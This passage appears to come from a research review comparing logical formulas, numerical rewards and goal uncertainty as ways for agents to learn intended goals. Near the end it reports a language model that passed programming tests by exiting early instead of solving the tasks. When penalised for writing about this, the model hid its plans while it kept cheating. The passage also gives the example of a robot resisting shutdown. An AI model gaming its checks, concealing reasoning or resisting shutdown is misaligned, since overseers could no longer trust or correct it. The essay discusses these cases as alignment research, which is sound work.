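### Rushby's later theory

In 2023, Rushby gave a fuller account of how one agent could convey an idea to another without language, which he calls the "Shared Intentionality First" theory. He proposes that the ability to share goals and plans evolved before language, and that rationality and consciousness developed from the same mechanisms. An agent that can explain a plan to someone else can also explain it to itself, which Rushby takes to be the basis of rational thought.

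In the main example, Alice wants to cross a ravine by laying a fallen tree across it, but the tree is too heavy for her to move alone. Bob has never seen a log bridge, and this one exists only in Alice's mind, so he watches her struggle without understanding how to help. If she were cracking nuts with a stone, he could copy her because he could see both the goal and the technique.

As in the 2019 paper, she has to abstract her idea into a description that Bob can "concretize", or turn back into activity in his own brain. Here she can build it from concepts he already has, such as "walk", "on top of", "fallen tree" and "ravine". She might scrape a small ditch in the earth, lay a twig over it, walk her fingers across the twig and point to the log. Bob has to recognise that this is a mime and extract the concepts from it.

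Alice could give many explanations, and she has to choose one that will work for Bob. She can't compare his resulting state with hers directly, because their brains or programs may store the same idea differently. Instead, she simulates in her own terms how he would concretize each one, and chooses the explanation e that minimises

error(Alice's simulation of Bob interpreting e, Alice's idea).

For example, if Bob already knew about log-bridges, pointing at the log might be enough. The teacher in Ho and colleagues' model makes a similar choice, where the explanations are trajectories and the idea is a reward.

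Rushby thus relaxes the 2019 assumption that both agents make the same inferences. Alice needs only a model of Bob, and she can revise it when an explanation fails. Rushby suggests that she could search for an explanation by making predictions and correcting the errors, as many neuroscientists believe the brain does in perception. But his account is less definite than the 2019 method, since he does not build the agents or specify how to measure the error.

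Rushby notes that conveying a complete idea may take several messages, and credits the 2019 paper with a way to do this. But he also holds that conveying a new idea requires a deliberate, symbolic act such as Alice's mime, and that merely watching behaviour is not enough. This limits what Bob can learn from the 2018 method. If "lay the log across the ravine" is already a candidate, a learner that allows for failed attempts might well infer it from Alice's pushing and pulling. But if the idea is new to Bob, it probably isn't in his candidate set, and watching her for longer won't add it.

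Rushby suspects that robots built like Alice and Bob would not be conscious, even though he bases their design on mechanisms he thinks produce consciousness in humans. He thinks it is too early to count this against the theory, because current descriptions of consciousness may be too crude for anyone to recognise its beginnings in a machine.

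## Formulas, numbers or uncertainty about the goal

Jha and Rushby have Alice and Bob exchange logical formulas. Most researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to earn reward, would use numerical rewards instead. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, would have Alice avoid settling on a single goal while she can still learn more about what Bob wants.

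### The case against numerical rewards

Jha and Rushby make two complaints about numerical rewards. The first is that these rewards lack logical structure, so an agent cannot reason over them. If an agent learns that a square is worth −5, for example, it can't tell from the number whether the demonstrator dislikes the square or dislikes being wet afterwards. This matters to Jha and Rushby because they want agents to examine their own goals. The second complaint is that rewards learned separately do not combine. An agent may learn one reward for recharging and another for carrying a parcel, but it has no principled way to turn them into a reward for doing both at once.

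Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues add that a learned reward can fail after a small change in the world. They removed the water and drying squares from their grid, leaving only the task of recharging without touching lava, and learned a reward by standard inverse reinforcement learning. A robot maximising this reward avoided the lava and recharged. When they then removed one recharging square, the robot maximising the same reward went through the lava.

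The failure depends on discounting, which makes later rewards count for less. With their discount factor of 0.69, a reward k steps away is multiplied by 0.69ᵏ. Suppose recharging gives a reward of 10 and crossing lava gives a reward of −2. One route takes four steps and crosses lava on the second, while a safe route takes eight. The lava route's total is 10 × 0.69⁴ − 2 × 0.69², or about 1.3, and the safe route's is 10 × 0.69⁸, or about 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.95, the safe route has the higher total, about 6.6 compared with 6.3.

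Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues acknowledge that other discount factors would avoid the lava. But someone would have to notice the problem and choose one, which defeats the purpose of learning the task automatically. The formula H ¬red ∧ O yellow needs no adjustment, because crossing lava violates it on any map. Still, this is a single example with three features and a steep discount, so it doesn't show how often the failure happens.

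### The case for a single number

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of a scalar reward. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) go further and propose that intelligence, including perception, knowledge and learning, serves to maximise reward.

A numerical reward is attractive because it settles trade-offs. A self-driving taxi has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use, and eventually it must act as if saving some number of minutes justified a small risk. Silver and colleagues, quoted in the critical reply *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), claim that one reward can represent weighted objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk.

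A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gives this position its best support. It concerns preferences between gambles, and has four conditions:

- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** preferences never go round in a circle.
- **Independence:** mixing both gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
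- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Anyone who meets all four conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some number, even if they have never written it down. Someone who rejects all numerical goals therefore has to say which condition a sensible goal may break.

### The case for staying uncertain

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues model helping someone as a two-player game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The human and the robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it is, so the robot does well only by helping the human get what they want. The robot assigns a probability to each possible reward and updates these probabilities as it watches the human.

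In one of their examples, a human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, the human slightly prefers staples. Working alone, this human would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. If the robot starts out thinking all values of θ are equally likely and assumes the human is being efficient, the two staples tell it only that θ is below 0.5. Its average guess is then 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the human. If the human instead made one of each to signal near-indifference, and the robot understood, it would make 50 of each, worth 50. The human would give up 0.02 to gain 4.1, so efficient behaviour is not always the best demonstration.

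In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) extend this uncertainty to rewards that a designer has written. They treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, because the designer probably chose it for the behaviour it produced on the maps they had in mind. If those maps contained only dirt, grass and a target, any value for lava would have produced the same behaviour, so the robot should treat lava's value as unknown. In their experiments, the robot samples several rewards that fit the evidence and plans for the worst of them, which usually keeps it off the lava.

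The robot must plan for the worst case because, with no chance to learn more, maximising the average over its guesses would make it behave as if it were certain of the average reward. But this caution also keeps it away from unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect it will need to ask the designer questions.

Until recently, the main objection to this approach was that nobody could make it work with more than about 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistant that helps people construct houses in a Minecraft-like game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A simulated builder completed 70.8% of a house in 200 actions when working alone, and 79.8% in 158 actions with the assistant. Human players also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as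 an expert human. When the assistant built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it inferred the right height and removed the rest. However, its designers had trained it on a collection of other houses, which gave it a good idea of what people might want to build.

Jha and Rushby partly adopt this position. Their method computes a probability for every candidate formula but acts only on the most probable one. Suppose a robot is standing in water, with a recharging square beside it and a drying square a few moves away. Given the evidence, "avoid lava, then recharge" has a 55% probability, and the same task with a rule to dry off before recharging has 45%. If the robot acts on the likelier formula and recharges at once, it has a 45% chance of breaking the drying rule. If it considered both formulas, it could dry off first, which satisfies either one and takes only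 a few more moves.

An AI can stay uncertain about its goal even if that goal isn't numerical. The unknown θ can stand for anything that encodes the task, such as a formula or, as Laidlaw and colleagues suggest, a set of tests that a program should pass.

### What formulas and rewards can express

Because Jha and Rushby treat a formula as a 0-or-1 reward, their real disagreement is with Markovian rewards.

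Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that such rewards cannot express some simple tasks, such as to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The same problem arises when a robot must paint two rooms different colours. Let white and black earn *a* and *b* in the first room, and *c* and *d* in the second. The two acceptable results earn *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*, and the two unacceptable ones *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*. Both pairs add up to the same total, so the acceptable results cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones. If the robot could see the first room's colour while painting the second, that colour would be part of the state and the problem would disappear.

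Abel and colleagues also show that a task can be expressible by a reward in each of two environments even when no single reward expresses it in both. The lava example therefore looks less unusual, since a designer who doesn't know the map may be unable to write a reward that works on every possible map. For a known environment, however, their efficient algorithm finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

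Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identify what a Markovian reward requires. If preferences over histories meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, every history *h* has a value *u(h)*. The reward for a step is then the change it makes:

reward = *u*(history including the step) − *u*(history before it).

These rewards add up to the value of the whole history, but each may depend on everything that came before. Making the reward Markovian requires a fifth condition. Under this condition, adding the same step to the start of two histories may shrink the difference in value between them, but must never reverse it or create one where there was none.

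The drying rule breaks the fifth condition. Going straight to yellow and visiting brown on the way both complete the task, so someone who cares only about the task is indifferent between them. If a step onto blue is added before each route, only the one through brown still completes the task, so that person now prefers it.

Scoring a whole trajectory 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't meets the original four conditions, because the expected score is the probability of satisfying the formula. A history-dependent reward can therefore express anything a formula can. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the reward hypothesis excludes goals that are incomparable or have no common measure. Ranking behaviour by its chance of satisfying one formula excludes them too.

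Numbers can also express goals that formulas cannot. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues concede that "run as fast as possible" is not a yes-or-no goal. They suggest replacing it with "win the race", which makes an agent hurry if every extra step brings some risk of losing. This often works, but it gives a runner who cannot win no reason to prefer second place to third.

*Reward machines* combine memory with numbers. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define one as a small automaton that changes state when certain events happen and issues rewards according to its state. For a task that ends at the first recharge, the drying rule needs two working states:

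| Machine state | On blue | On brown | On red | On yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | become wet | stay dry | end, reward 0 | end, reward 1 |
| Wet | stay wet | become dry | end, reward 0 | end, reward 0 |

The reward is Markovian once the agent tracks the machine's state as well as its own square. A designer could rank recharging while wet above touching lava by changing the last entry to 0.3. Reward machines can express every Markovian reward, but not rewards that need unlimited counting, such as one that depends on how many times a robot has visited a square.

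Reward machines also weaken Jha and Rushby's complaint about structure. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that somebody has to program the reward anyway, so the agent may as well see the program. The agent can then break the task into stages, or work out what reward a move would have earned if the agent had been wet.

Mathematical results therefore settle most of the dispute about expressiveness. It is still unclear how often ordinary tasks depend on history that a designer would not think to include in the state. Researchers could help answer this by taking a large collection of recorded household or driving tasks and counting those that a Markovian reward over the robot's own sensor readings could not express.

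### Combining goals

If an agent learns from separate demonstrations that recharging has a reward of 10 and touching lava has a reward of −5, it can add the two rewards. If it instead learns the formulas O yellow and H ¬red, it can join them with "and", which gives a trajectory the lower of its two scores.

| Trajectory | Sum of rewards | Conjunction of formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Recharges, avoids lava | 10 | 1 |
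| Recharges, touches lava | 5 | 0 |
| Doesn't recharge, avoids lava | 0 | 0 |
| Doesn't recharge, touches lava | −5 | 0 |

If there is a safe route to yellow, both methods favour it. If the only route crosses lava, an agent maximising the sum takes it, because its total is then 5 rather than 0. A lava penalty above 10 would fix this, but the right penalty depends on the value of recharging and may change whenever somebody adds another goal. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues make the same objection to weighted sums, whose results vary with the scale of each reward and the discount factor.

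The conjunction never rewards touching lava, but when no safe route exists, every option scores 0, so the agent has no reason to avoid lava. The agent may also take a large risk to reach yellow. If the only route has a 90% chance of a slip into lava, an agent maximising its chance of success will take it, because staying put cannot succeed. With a reward of 10 for yellow and a penalty of 20 for lava, an agent maximising the sum would stay put, because the route is worth at most 10 − 0.9 × 20 = −8.

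One remedy is to measure how well a trajectory satisfies a formula. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) use scores that are positive when a trajectory satisfies the formula and negative when it does not. The size of the score reflects the margin, so a near miss ranks above a bad failure. A conjunction takes the lower of its parts' scores. However, when they run several reward machines together, they add up the rewards using weights that somebody has to choose.

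Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, instead keep safety separate from the reward. They argue that a reward of 1 for completing a formula comes too rarely to guide learning in complex settings, so their program also gives credit for reaching subgoals. It separately predicts which actions will lead to a safety violation and excludes them. The program outperformed earlier methods on a range of simulated control tasks, and they also used it to guide a robot arm through a cluttered cabinet.

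Such constraints can be hard to reconcile with the reward hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues show that an objective such as "maximise this while keeping the average of that above a limit" can violate the independence and continuity conditions, so a single scalar reward cannot always represent it. They conclude that such objectives do not always count as goals in their sense, though an engineer might reasonably decide instead that the conditions are too strict.

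The 2018 grid-world experiment didn't compare combined formulas with combined learned rewards. For a stronger test, researchers could use the same demonstrations to teach two tasks separately to a formula learner and a reward learner. They would then combine the two formulas, combine the two rewards, and count the violations under each combination on new maps, including some where the tasks conflict.

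### Whether the goal that fits is the one intended

A formula or a reward can fit every demonstration and still miss what the demonstrator wanted. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' 2017 experiments, a robot has two sensors that always agree during training. On the test maps, one sensor classifies lava as grass and the other classifies it as the target. A robot that follows the written reward literally may head for the lava, while a robot that is unsure which sensor to trust goes to a target that both sensors identify.

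Formulas have the same weakness. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) point out that a formal task means nothing to an agent until something connects its symbols to what the agent perceives. They train a classifier to make that connection. If such a classifier mistook lava for grass, a robot could walk into lava while its perceptions still satisfied H ¬red.

A similar problem arises with language models. Developers often reward a model when its answer passes an automatic check, such as a set of software tests or a proof checker. Like a specification, these checks accept or reject behaviour, and a model can learn to pass them without serving their purpose. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that, while training on programming tasks, learned to pass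 the tests without solving the tasks, for example by making the program exit before all the tests had run. When the researchers penalised it for writing about such plans in its reasoning, it learned to hide them and often went on cheating.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test for telling intended effects from side effects. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would be just as willing to take some other action that was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intends to collect the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were sure to get the money anyway, but he doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway.

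The test also covers means to an end. A robot that resists shutdown so it can fetch coffee intends to stay on, because it would stop resisting if something else guaranteed it would stay on.

In the grid example, this test shows why demonstrations may not be enough. If someone crosses water on every trip, O blue fits all the demonstrations, whether they want to get wet or are just taking the shortest route. An observer could open an equally short dry route and see whether they switch. Similarly, a developer could guarantee that a language model's program will pass the tests and see whether the model still tries to write one that works. Ward and colleagues' behavioural version of the definition relies on such changes, and it matches the agent's own reasons only if the agent adapts optimally to them. A fixed set of recorded demonstrations includes such changes only if somebody planned them.

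Staying uncertain helps here only if the intended goal is among the possibilities the agent considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say this of their own method, and it also applies to Jha and Rushby's candidate set. To measure how much staying uncertain helps, researchers could train agents on the same demonstrations and place them in situations where the best-fitting goal and the intended one require different actions. If agents that kept several candidates and asked questions did no better than agents that acted on the most probable formula, Jha and Rushby's simpler approach would be good enough.

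Developers now also state their intentions in ordinary prose. For example, Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models describes how the models should behave and why. Unlike a short temporal formula, prose can explain why a check exists, but a computer cannot verify compliance with it as exactly.

Jha and Rushby acknowledge that their method covers only behaviour recorded as a sequence in time and intentions that temporal logic can express. They say that creative tasks such as proving theorems and writing a mystery novel do not fit easily. They think such tasks will need a hierarchy in which agents build new intentions from ones they have already inferred.

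Part of the theorem example has since changed, because AI systems can now find proofs of difficult theorems and write them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Once a theorem is stated formally, an attempt either proves it or doesn't, so a score of 0 or 1 represents success well.

When a proof checker verifies the result, the goal is already written down as a formal statement, so nobody has to infer it from demonstrations. The checker cannot test whether that statement captures what mathematicians meant, or whether the theorem is worth proving. A mystery novel is harder still to evaluate, because no comparable checker exists for its quality.
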